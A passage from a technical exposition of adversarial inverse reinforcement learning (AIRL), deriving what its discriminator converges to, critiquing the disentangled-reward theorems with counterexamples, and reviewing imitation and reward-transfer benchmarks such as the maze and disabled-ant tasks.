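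$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t f_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t f_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big].$$

This is the maximum-entropy RL objective with $f_\theta$ as the reward. The $\log\pi$ term depends on the policy being trained, but an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can treat it as a fixed number. This leaves out only the average of the gradient of $\log\pi$ under $\pi$, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1.

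### How the two terms compete

The policy's reward for an action is $f$ minus the log-probability it assigns to that action. Suppose that in some state the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2, that $f$ already equals the logarithms of these probabilities, and that the learner still picks each action half the time. The reward is then $\log 0.8 - \log 0.5 = 0.47$ for action 1 and $\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 = -0.92$ for action 2, so the learner shifts towards action 1. If it overshoots to 0.9, the rewards become −0.12 and 0.69, and it shifts back. At 0.8 both rewards are zero. Without the $-\log\pi$ term, action 1 would always have the higher reward, and the learner would learn to choose it every time.

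The discriminator classifies a step as the expert's exactly when $f(s,a) > \log\pi(a|s)$, so the policy's log-probability is the threshold for $f$. To classify correctly, $f$ must be above that threshold on the expert's steps and below it on the policy's. The more probable an action is under the policy, the higher $f$ must be for the discriminator to attribute that action to the expert.

The balance depends on the entropy having a weight of exactly 1. Fu and colleagues list an entropy regularizer with weight 0.1 for three of their tasks. If this is added to the entropy already in $\hat r$, the learner converges to a policy slightly more random than the expert's.

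### The fixed point is an advantage

Training ends, in theory, when the policy $\pi$ equals the expert's policy $\pi_E$. The two sets of steps are then indistinguishable, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2. From $D = 1/2$ it follows that $\exp f = \pi$, and therefore

$$f^*(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s) = A^*(s,a).$$

The second equality holds when the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense at temperature 1. At any other temperature, $f^*$ is the soft advantage divided by that temperature.

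A task's reward might be 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else. The advantage also includes the soft values of the states before and after the action.

Even far from the goal, $f^*$ is higher for an action that leads towards it, because $V^*$ is higher along the route. But this is the route in the training environment, and $f^*$ still assigns higher values to the same turns if a wall later blocks it.

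An agent that optimizes $f^* = \log\pi_E$ in a new environment picks its actions with the same probabilities as the expert did in the old one. Under this reward, every state has a soft value of zero, so an action's value does not depend on where it leads, and the maximum-entropy policy is $\pi_E$ under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues describe the advantage as a valid but "heavily entangled" reward, and report cases where optimizing it only reproduces the expert's old behaviour.

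The result also means that a converged, unrestricted $f$ contains no information beyond what is already in the learned policy. This form of AIRL may work well for imitation, but $f$ must be restricted before it can help recover a reward.

### What $f$ contains before convergence

The derivation above relies on the learner having already become the expert. Suppose instead that the discriminator is optimal but the learner is not. Write $\rho_E(s,a)$ and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, that is, the distributions of state-action pairs that they visit. The optimal logit is the log of their ratio, and each factors into a distribution over states and a policy:

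$$f^*(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s) = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho_E(s)\,\pi_E(a|s)}{\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)}.$$

The $\log\pi(a|s)$ on each side cancels, which leaves

$$f^*(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s) + \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

Subtracting the policy's log-probability removes only part of the learner from the target. If the expert spends 10% of its time in a state and the learner 1%, every action in that state gets an extra $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, including actions the expert hardly ever takes. This bonus shrinks as the learner visits the state more often. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi et al., 2020) derives the same dependence, though its formula omits the logarithm, and concludes that $f$ is not a stationary reward. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau et al., 2020) points out that a structured discriminator for single steps assumes that expert and learner visit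 states equally often, which is false until the learner recovers the expert's policy.

Finn and colleagues' trajectory-level discriminator, whose target stays fixed, does not have this problem. AIRL gave up that property in exchange for lower variance.

Keeping old samples adds another term. If the negative examples come from a pool of earlier policies with state distribution $\bar\rho(s)$ and average policy $\bar\pi(a|s)$, while the logit subtracts the current $\log\pi$, the same calculation gives

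$$f^*(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s) + \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\bar\rho(s)} + \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\bar\pi(a|s)}.$$

The last term changes with every policy update. It may be minor with 20 iterations of small updates, but it may not be with a long memory.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ at a single state-action pair is also informative:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial f(s,a)} = \rho_\pi(s,a)\,D(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\,\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

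Where neither the expert nor the learner goes, both terms are zero and nothing constrains $f$, so its value depends on how the network extrapolates. In the appendix to the AIRL paper, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for all states and actions at the optimum, but the loss enforces this only where there are data. This hardly matters for imitation, but a changed environment can easily take an agent to states that neither the expert nor the learner visited. $f$ can also rise without limit where only the expert goes, because the derivative is always negative there, and fall without limit where only the learner goes. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) clipped the logit to between −10 and 10 in their experiments for *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*.

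Fu and colleagues also claim that AIRL's discriminator follows the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. Up to sign, they differentiate the classification loss to get

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[\partial_\theta f_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}\left[\frac{\exp f_\theta}{\frac12\exp f_\theta + \frac12\pi}\,\partial_\theta f_\theta\right],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mu_t$ mixes expert and policy samples at time $t$. They then multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the learner's state distribution, so that the numerator becomes $\hat p_\theta(s,a) = \exp f_\theta(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s)$. If $\hat p_\theta$ were the state-action distribution of the optimal policy for the reward $f_\theta$, the fraction would be the importance weight that maximum-entropy IRL needs. According to the appendix, this is the case once the policy is optimal for $f_\theta$.

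That condition isn't enough. Suppose a problem has one step and two actions, and $f_\theta$ is zero for both. The optimal policy gives each action probability 1/2, but $\exp f_\theta$ is 1 for each, so $\hat p_\theta$ sums to 2 and isn't a probability distribution. The weights are right only if $\exp f_\theta$ is the optimal policy. Ni and colleagues find that all the necessary equalities hold together only at the global optimum, where the policy matches the expert and the discriminator is optimal. AIRL therefore has the correct global optimum, but its updates before reaching it are not gradient ascent on the likelihood of the demonstrations.

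### The divergence that the policy minimizes

The policy does follow a recognizable objective if the discriminator keeps up with it. Its reward is then the log-ratio of occupancies, and the average reward per step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\left[\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E).$$

The learner's distribution comes first in the KL divergence because the average is over the learner's own steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the same result from a general family of divergences and call this one the "reverse" KL divergence. (They write it as $D_f(\rho_E\|\rho_\pi)$ with $f(u) = -\log u$, and the direction is easy to misread because the expert comes first.) The equality is between gradients at the current policy. Fully optimizing the policy against one frozen discriminator would instead push it toward the states with the highest ratio, so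 the policy and discriminator updates have to alternate.

The divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s)) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi(s)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot|s))\big].$$

If $f$ were fixed at $\log\pi_E$, the policy would minimize only the second part, the mismatch between its actions and the expert's in the states it visits. The occupancy correction adds the first part, which draws the policy towards the states the expert visits often. The correction therefore helps to train the policy, although it also keeps $f$ from being a stable reward during training.

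With an unrestricted $f$, AIRL minimizes this divergence, because the policy's reward is the whole logit and $f$ can make the logit equal to the log-ratio of occupancies, just as a plain network can. Ni and colleagues dispute this because Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed a plain discriminator, and with AIRL's structured one $f$ would have to depend on the current policy. They are right about $f$, as the derivation above shows, but that dependence doesn't change the divergence. Their objection matters when $f$ is restricted, for example to a reward that depends only on states plus a shaping term, because the logit may then be unable to match the ratio.

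*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) recommends minimizing the reverse KL divergence when demonstrations show several distinct ways of doing a task, since imitating one of them is often enough. This direction leads a robot to pass an obstacle on one side instead of aiming for the middle. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a variant of AIRL, called FAIRL, that minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction. With four demonstration trajectories, AIRL scored 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924 on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, against −62 for behavioural cloning. On the four-legged Ant, AIRL scored 6,024, FAIRL 6,607 and behavioural cloning 82. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the advantage over cloning, and that their results neither support nor refute a benefit from the direction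 of the divergence. The experiment was unlikely to detect such a benefit because their experts did not have several distinct styles of movement.

### GAIL and its flat discriminator

GAIL, Ho and Ermon's imitation method, uses the same loop, but its discriminator $D(s,a)$ has no $\log\pi$ term in its logit. *Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, a survey, presents GAIL and AIRL as two choices of divergence in one minimax problem. GAIL's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, and with an optimal discriminator it minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, usually with an entropy bonus for the policy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, while AIRL's divergence is infinite if the learner visits anything that the expert never does.

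When GAIL's policy matches the expert, $D$ is 1/2 and the reward is $\log 2$ for every action in every state they visit. An agent trained from scratch on that final reward would learn nothing about the task. AIRL's discriminator is also 1/2 at this point, but one can discard $-\log\pi$ from its logit and keep $f$.

The choice of reward also affects which episode lengths are favoured, for reasons that have little to do with imitation. GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so a longer episode accumulates more reward, while $\log D$ is always negative and favours short episodes. AIRL's reward can have either sign. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that the positive reward did much better on tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls over. The advantage disappeared when they added an artificial final state that makes all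 episodes equally long, which suggests that part of it had come from rewarding the robot for staying upright.

### The imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, using 50 demonstrations from an expert trained with TRPO on the true reward. They scored the learners in the same environments used for training. The table gives the mean score over five runs, where higher is better.

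| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

AIRL and GAIL perform about equally well. Each scores higher on two tasks, and without a measure of spread there is no reason to conclude that either is better. Restricting AIRL's reward to states lowers the score only slightly on Pendulum and Swimmer but halves it on Half-Cheetah.

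GAN-GCL, given the same number of samples, came near the other methods only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it did no better than random actions, which score −11.5. On Ant it also did poorly, but better than random actions, which score −108.1. Fu and colleagues report that a discriminator over trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal. These results are good evidence for classifying single steps. They are weaker evidence about the $\log\pi$ term, because GAIL lacks it and performs as well. The comparison with GAIL is not a clean test of that term either, since the two methods also had different rewards and network architectures.

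### Removing the $\log\pi$ term

Orsini and colleagues ran the missing ablation, testing the effect of subtracting $\log\pi(a|s)$ from the discriminator's logit, in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. They implemented this and other design choices, over 50 in all, in one program and tested random combinations of them on ten continuous-control tasks. They could test the subtraction only with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), the two RL algorithms in the study that have stochastic policies.

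Subtracting $\log\pi$ significantly hurt performance, mainly when the policy was trained with SAC. SAC is off-policy, so it learns from stored experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy, while PPO learns almost entirely from fresh experience. The calculation above for old negative examples suggests an explanation. If the negatives come from a large store of past behaviour, the target for $f$ contains $\log(\pi/\bar\pi)$, so the network has to keep cancelling a term that changes with every update. A plain discriminator has no such term. The same study found that discriminators do best with as large a store of past samples as possible, which is the setting where subtracting the current $\log\pi$ makes least sense.

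This may also explain some of the bad results others have had with AIRL. Ni and colleagues report that it performed poorly "even after tremendous tuning", but they had replaced TRPO with SAC for a fair comparison with their own method.

In Orsini and colleagues' study, AIRL's reward formula did much better than its discriminator. The formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be used with any discriminator, and researchers often mean only the formula when they write "AIRL". Ghasemipour and colleagues, for instance, used an ordinary network as the discriminator in their runs. With demonstrations from trained agents and episodes of equal length, this reward was the best of those tested. With human demonstrations, which covered two tasks with a simulated robot hand, GAIL's reward was better. The people had stopped when they judged the task done, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps,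 so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrations perfectly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a divergence with a finite maximum works better in this situation.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, automatically tuned a range of algorithms in a common setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. So someone who only wants a policy that copies the expert has little reason to put $\log\pi$ in the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that Fu and colleagues introduced it for another purpose, to recover rewards that transfer to new environments, but their own study did not test transfer.

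## Disentangled rewards: the theorem and its premises

When $f$ is unrestricted, AIRL converges to the expert's soft advantage, and an agent that optimizes this advantage in a new environment repeats the expert's old choices. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term, and prove that the reward part equals the true reward up to a constant. The proof relies on five premises, and few real tasks satisfy all of them. Two of the paper's theorems are also overstated.

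### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell asked in 1999 which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer, as Fu and colleagues restate it, is to add the discounted potential of the next state and subtract the potential of the current one:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. The total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can affect, so the optimal policy stays the same under any dynamics. If the dynamics are unknown, no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

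Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the same result for soft-optimal agents. Shaping lowers the soft Q-value of every action in $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the soft advantages don't change. By contrast, multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes how randomly a soft-optimal agent acts, although it doesn't affect the behavior of an agent that always takes the best action.

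Shaping causes trouble when a learned reward depends on the action but not on the state it leads to. If $T(s,a)$ is the next state in the training environment, the learned reward is $\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$. When the dynamics change, $\hat r$ still uses the value of $\Phi$ at the old next state, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

Suppose that an expert can go left to an end state worth 1 or right to an end state worth 0, with no discounting. The soft value of the start state is $\log(e+1) \approx 1.313$, so the soft advantages are −0.313 for left and −1.313 for right, and the expert goes left with probability 0.73. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent that receives the old advantages as rewards for its actions still goes left 73% of the time, so it reaches the state worth 1 only 27% of the time. An agent that receives the rewards for the end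 states instead goes right 73% of the time, and so reaches the state worth 1 that often.

One can also attach the old advantages to the states the agent reaches, −0.313 for arriving at the good end and −1.313 for arriving at the bad one. This reward contains the same shaping, yet a policy trained on it after the swap does as well as one trained on the true reward.

### Two theorems about disentangled rewards

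Fu and colleagues call a reward $r'$ disentangled with respect to a true reward $r$ and a set of dynamics if $r'$ and $r$ have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Any reward that explains the expert's behavior is disentangled with respect to the training dynamics alone, so the definition is interesting when the set is large. It requires the policies to be exactly equal, and Fu and colleagues leave a version that allows some suboptimality to future work.

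By their Theorem 5.1, a state-only reward $r'(s)$ learned by IRL is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if the true reward $r(s)$ also depends only on the state, both rewards have the same optimal policy in the training environment, and the dynamics satisfy a "decomposability condition". This condition requires all states to be linked with one another. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

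For the proof, let $u(s)$ be the soft value of $s$ under $r$ minus its soft value under $r'$. Equal policies mean equal soft advantages, and from these it follows that

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')\,|\,s,a] - u(s) \qquad\text{for every action } a.$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. Fu and colleagues conclude that $u$ has the same value at every state that can follow $s$. Linking then extends this equality to all states, so $u$ is constant and the two rewards differ by a constant. The conclusion about successors holds for deterministic dynamics but not for random ones, as a counterexample below shows.

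Theorem 5.2 is a converse: if the true reward depends only on the state, a reward $r'(s,a,s')$ that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. This is correct for rewards of the form $r'(s,a)$. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, the true reward makes them equally good. The learned reward must do so too, so it can't vary with the action. Fu and colleagues instead use an example with swapped actions, in which the agent ends up in a loop and loses 1 unit of reward on each pass.

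But the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and there it is false. The reward $r(s) + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ isn't state-only, but by the shaping result it has the same optimal policy as $r(s)$ under all dynamics. The paper's example doesn't contradict this, because it assigns the shaped reward to actions. Ni and colleagues repeat the theorem in its general form and refer to the original proof. The mistake matters little for AIRL, since a state-only reward is still a safe choice. It does mean that the shaping term isn't the cause of failed transfer if the reward takes the actual next state as an input.

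### Splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$

The modified discriminator still has the logit $f - \log\pi(a|s)$, but $f$ now looks at the next state and has a fixed form:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Both $g$ and $h$ are learned. The general method also allows $g(s,a)$, but the theorem requires $g(s)$, which depends only on the state. $g$ is meant to become the reward, while $h$ accounts for the shaping. Without $h$, $f$ would also depend only on the state and couldn't represent the advantage, which differs between actions in the same state.

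At the optimum $f$ equals the expert's soft advantage. With deterministic dynamics and a state-only reward, this is $r(s) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which already has the right form. To see whether another $g$ and $h$ could give the same sum, write $\delta(s) = h(s) - V^*(s)$. Then

$$g(s) - r(s) = \delta(s) - \gamma\,\delta(s')$$

for every state $s'$ that can follow $s$. The left side doesn't mention $s'$, so $\delta$ is the same at all successors of $s$. If all states are linked, $\delta$ is a constant $c$ everywhere, and

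$$h(s) = V^*(s) + c, \qquad g(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma)c.$$

This is the paper's Theorem C.1. In the example with two end states, $g$ would assign them rewards that differ by 1, and $h$ would account for the 1.313 that made the advantages specific to the start state.

The restriction on $g$, combined with data on where the actions lead, turns the expert's log-probabilities into a reward. The adversarial training contributes less to this result. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists four restrictions that the argument needs: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, a well-connected environment that the data cover, and exact convergence. The model also assumes from the start that the expert is soft-optimal.

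### The expert is exactly soft-optimal

The equation $\log\pi_E = A^*$ holds only for a soft-optimal expert, and people are roughly soft-optimal at best. The mildest violation is an expert with a different temperature, which only rescales the recovered reward. An expert who never takes the second-best action is a much bigger problem, because the expert's choices don't show how much worse the other actions are.

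The best reply to this objection is that one can test the premise, at least together with the assumption of a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward explains a soft-optimal expert if and only if there is a function $v$ of the state with

$$\log\frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\pi_E(a_0|s)} = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a_0]\big)$$

for all states and actions, where $a_0$ is any fixed action. With 16 states and 4 actions, this gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns, so an expert with other habits would almost certainly fail the test. If no exact solution exists, they suggest a least-squares one. However, the test requires the transition probabilities, and AIRL's main attraction is that it works without them.

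Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claim that AIRL can't recover a disentangled reward if SAC trains the policy, because the recovered reward then contains an extra term, the discounted average of $\alpha\log\pi$ at the next step, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. They recommend PPO for learning the reward. But their derivation assumes that the expert maximizes reward alone while the learner also values entropy. They say Fu and colleagues make the same assumption about the expert, but that proof uses the softened maximum. If expert and learner both value entropy at the same temperature, the extra term appears on both sides and cancels. Their theorem therefore describes a mismatch between expert and learner, and isn't in itself a reason to avoid SAC.

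### The true reward depends only on the state

In many tasks, the reward penalizes actions, for example for the energy that a robot uses. A state-only $g$ can't represent such penalties. Letting $g$ depend on the action brings back the earlier ambiguity, because $g = \log\pi_E$ with $h = 0$ fits the demonstrations perfectly.

Including the previous state and action in the current state turns a reward for taking an action into a reward for having taken it, but this breaks the linking condition. A state that records $s$ as the previous state can only follow $s$, so no state can lead to two states that record different previous states, and the shaping ambiguity returns.

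More promising replies bring in other information. Economists study the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Kang proves that their model and maximum-entropy IRL are equivalent. The economists' standard solution, due to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. If the known reward is zero and $a_s$ is the action in question, the soft values satisfy

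$$V^*(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')\,|\,s,a_s] - \log\pi_E(a_s|s),$$

which has exactly one solution, and the rewards of all other actions follow from it. This works for random dynamics and for rewards that depend on actions. Kang describes the assumption as a normalization and not a restriction, which is fair as long as the environment stays the same. For transfer, the assumed rewards have to be true. A wrong one adds a shaping term that depends on the old dynamics, which is the very problem that AIRL tries to solve.

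Another option is to watch the expert in two environments. In the example above, an expert who starts going right after the swap cares about the end states, while one who keeps going left presumably likes going left. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same reward are enough to identify that reward up to a constant, even if it depends on actions, as long as the environments' dynamics or discount factors differ in the right way.

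Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how different the environments have to be for a recovered reward to transfer. In each environment, the reward changes that leave the optimal policy unchanged form a linear space. Principal angles, which generalize the angle between two planes, describe how close two such spaces are. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the optimal policy. The larger the second-smallest angle, the better the recovered reward transfers to a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this result and also cites a companion theorem for similar old and new dynamics. If even the largest angle between their spaces is small, the learned reward transfers locally.

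A deadline can also replace the second environment. If the reward doesn't change over time but the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the expert behaves differently as the end approaches, and this change reveals more about the reward. Kim and colleagues showed this for deterministic environments in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. For example, one deterministic environment is enough if the agent can stay in the initial state, can reach every state from it within $d$ steps, and has at least $d+1$ steps.

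### The dynamics are deterministic

Fu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics when they prove that AIRL recovers $g$ and $h$, but not in Theorem 5.1, which is false without this assumption. A counterexample has two states and any number of actions, and every action leads to each state with probability 1/2. All states are linked, since each state can lead to both. But actions don't affect the next state, so the soft-optimal policy is uniform for every state-only reward. If the true reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, IRL might recover the reverse, which explains the expert equally well. In a new environment where the agent can choose its next state, the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour.

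The error in the proof is the claim that $u$ must be the same at every successor of $s$. The equation only requires the average of $u$ over successors to be the same for every action. Here $u$ is 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and its average is zero whatever the agent does.

Cao and colleagues published essentially the same counterexample in 2021. It has a single action, and every transition is possible. They say that Fu and colleagues don't state the role of actions precisely, and that on some readings the condition isn't sufficient. Their own condition is necessary and sufficient. A state-only reward can be identified up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value, in each state, is the same for every action. Kang gives an equivalent condition.

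For deterministic dynamics, this reduces to linking. With random dynamics, linking is enough if each state has as many linearly independent next-state distributions as possible next states. The counterexample fails this condition because it has two possible next states but only one distribution.

Identification can also be very weak. Suppose one action leads to the first state with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49, so the condition now holds. With $\gamma$ close to 1 and true rewards that differ by 1, the expert's log-odds between the actions are about 0.02. Inferring the difference in reward requires dividing the log-odds by 0.02, which multiplies any error in them by 50. After 40,000 observed choices, the log-odds have a standard error of 0.01, so the inferred difference of 1 has a standard error of 0.5. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations must be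 well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution.

Even where the reward is identifiable, AIRL may not find it. Suppose that in the example with two end states, each action leads to the wrong end state 10% of the time. The expert's log-probabilities are then −0.371 for left and −1.171 for right. The discriminator is optimal only if $f = \log\pi_E(a|s)$ on every observed transition. But the agent can reach the good end state by either action, and $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ has the same value in both cases, so it can't equal both −0.371 and −1.171. Gleave and Toyer make this point in general terms. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing $f$ in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but they don't prove that training on such estimates recovers the reward.

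The simplest defence is that many simulated environments are deterministic, so the problem doesn't arise there. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attempt a more ambitious defence by replacing linking with a condition on $P$, the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the expert chooses the actions. According to them, in the limit where the discount factor approaches 1, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if and only if $P - I$ has rank $|\mathcal S| - 1$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states.

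The two-state counterexample refutes this as well. Every entry of $P$ is 1/2, so $P - I$ has rank 1, as required, but the reward isn't identifiable. The mistake is averaging over the expert's actions, which removes the comparison between actions that identification depends on. After averaging, the equation is $(\gamma P - I)u = r' - r$. The matrix $\gamma P - I$ is invertible for any $\gamma$ below 1, so the equation has a solution $u$ for every difference $r' - r$.

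The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example with three states, where the first and third lead only to themselves and the middle one leads to each state with probability 1/3. The rank is 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL can't recover the reward. But if the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, then $u$ must be equal at all three states and the reward is identifiable.

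Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also show that a large random transition matrix satisfies their rank condition with high probability, and infer that poor transfer comes from the RL algorithm and not from AIRL itself. This doesn't follow, because their condition doesn't guarantee identification. They may still be right about random environments, since Cao and colleagues' condition also almost always holds if each action has its own random transition matrix. But real environments aren't random in this sense. A robot, for example, can only move to nearby states, and regularities like this cause Cao and colleagues' condition to fail.

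### All states are linked

The simplest failure of linking is a pair of states that always alternate. Gleave and Toyer also give a more realistic case, a grid coloured like a chessboard in which every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell. Each move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so no white cell is ever linked to a black one.

One can then add any amount $c$ to the reward of every white cell and subtract $c/\gamma$ from that of every black cell. Over two steps starting on white, the changes cancel because the second is multiplied by $\gamma$, so the agent behaves as before. But if the new environment has a "stay" action and $c$ is large, the agent will stop on a white cell and collect $c$ forever, regardless of the goal.

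Adding the same action to the training environment would have prevented this, because a state that can lead to itself is linked to all its successors. Fu and colleagues give this as one way to satisfy the condition if the agent can get from any state to any other. They also say, without showing it, that all their experimental environments satisfy the condition. Ni and colleagues call it "mild" and make the same claim for their own environments. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as Atari games or simulated robots satisfy it. Cao and colleagues describe the condition in a way that is easier to check. Linking fails if there is a set of states, not containing every state, that the agent enters exactly when it was in some other fixed set one step before. Including a clock in the state makes linking fail, for instance, because the agent is at time 5 exactly when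 it was at time 4 one step earlier.

How much a failure matters in practice depends on the new environment. If the agent still alternates between white and black there, the extra rewards still cancel. The theorem guarantees transfer to all dynamics, but a user who cares about one particular change needs transfer only for that change.

### Training reaches the optimum

The theorem describes $g$ once the policy has matched the expert and the discriminator is optimal. Gleave and Toyer stress that AIRL has no general guarantee of getting there. It is possible to work out what $g$ contains if only the discriminator is optimal. As the previous section showed, $f$ then equals the soft advantage plus $\log(\rho_E(s)/\rho_\pi(s))$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the state distributions of expert and learner. The extra term depends only on the state, so the argument for $g$ and $h$ goes through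 with $r$ plus this term in place of $r$:

$$g(s) = r(s) + \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} + \text{const}.$$

So the restriction to states, which was supposed to purify the reward, puts the whole of the learner's error into $g$.

This error shrinks as AIRL's learner improves, and one can monitor it by testing whether a flexible discriminator can distinguish new demonstrations from the learner's behaviour. If it can't, the two state distributions are probably close. But this check covers only states that the expert or the learner visits, and other states matter in a changed environment. In their continuous-control tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for $g$ and a neural network only for $h$. A linear $g$ has less freedom in unvisited states, so this choice may have helped their rewards transfer for reasons that the theorem doesn't cover.

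## Experiments on whether AIRL rewards transfer

To test whether a learned reward transfers, researchers learn it in one environment, change the dynamics, train a new policy on it, and score that policy with the true reward. Fu and colleagues ran this test on small random decision processes, a maze and a simulated four-legged robot. AIRL's reward transferred when it could depend only on the state, but not when it could also depend on the action. Later results range from near-perfect transfer to complete failure, and seem to depend heavily on which RL algorithm trains the policy.

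### Random decision processes

The smallest test used randomly generated decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent starts in state 1 and receives a reward of 1 for any action in state 0, so the true reward depends only on the state, as the theorem requires. Fu and colleagues trained the policies with soft value iteration, which computes the soft-optimal policy directly when the state space is small, so imperfect policy training can't explain the results.

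The state-only reward matched the true reward up to a constant, while the state-action reward was a shaped advantage. When Fu and colleagues then drew a new transition matrix, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, but one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random actions.

The theory predicts a failure of about this size, because an agent trained on the old advantages repeats the expert's old choices. If the new transitions are unrelated to the old ones, those choices are no better on average than random. This makes the test about as hard as possible for the state-action reward. In practice, the dynamics usually change only in part, so the old choices keep some of their value.

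The success of the state-only reward is more surprising. Under Cao and colleagues' condition, the expert's behaviour probably determined the reward here, but the dynamics were random, so the theory did not guarantee that AIRL would find it.

### The maze and the disabled ant

In the maze, a point mass has to reach a goal behind a wall. The way around the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. The other task uses the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that learns to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. The intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled one must first turn to face forwards and then crawl on its hind legs, so copying the old gait does not work.

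The table gives the scores Fu and colleagues report, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better. GAIL does not produce a usable reward, so its row shows the old policy in the new environment, without retraining. The other rows show new policies trained in that environment with TRPO.

| | State-only reward? | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | No | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | Yes | −41.8 | −43.4 |
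| AIRL | No | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | Yes | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
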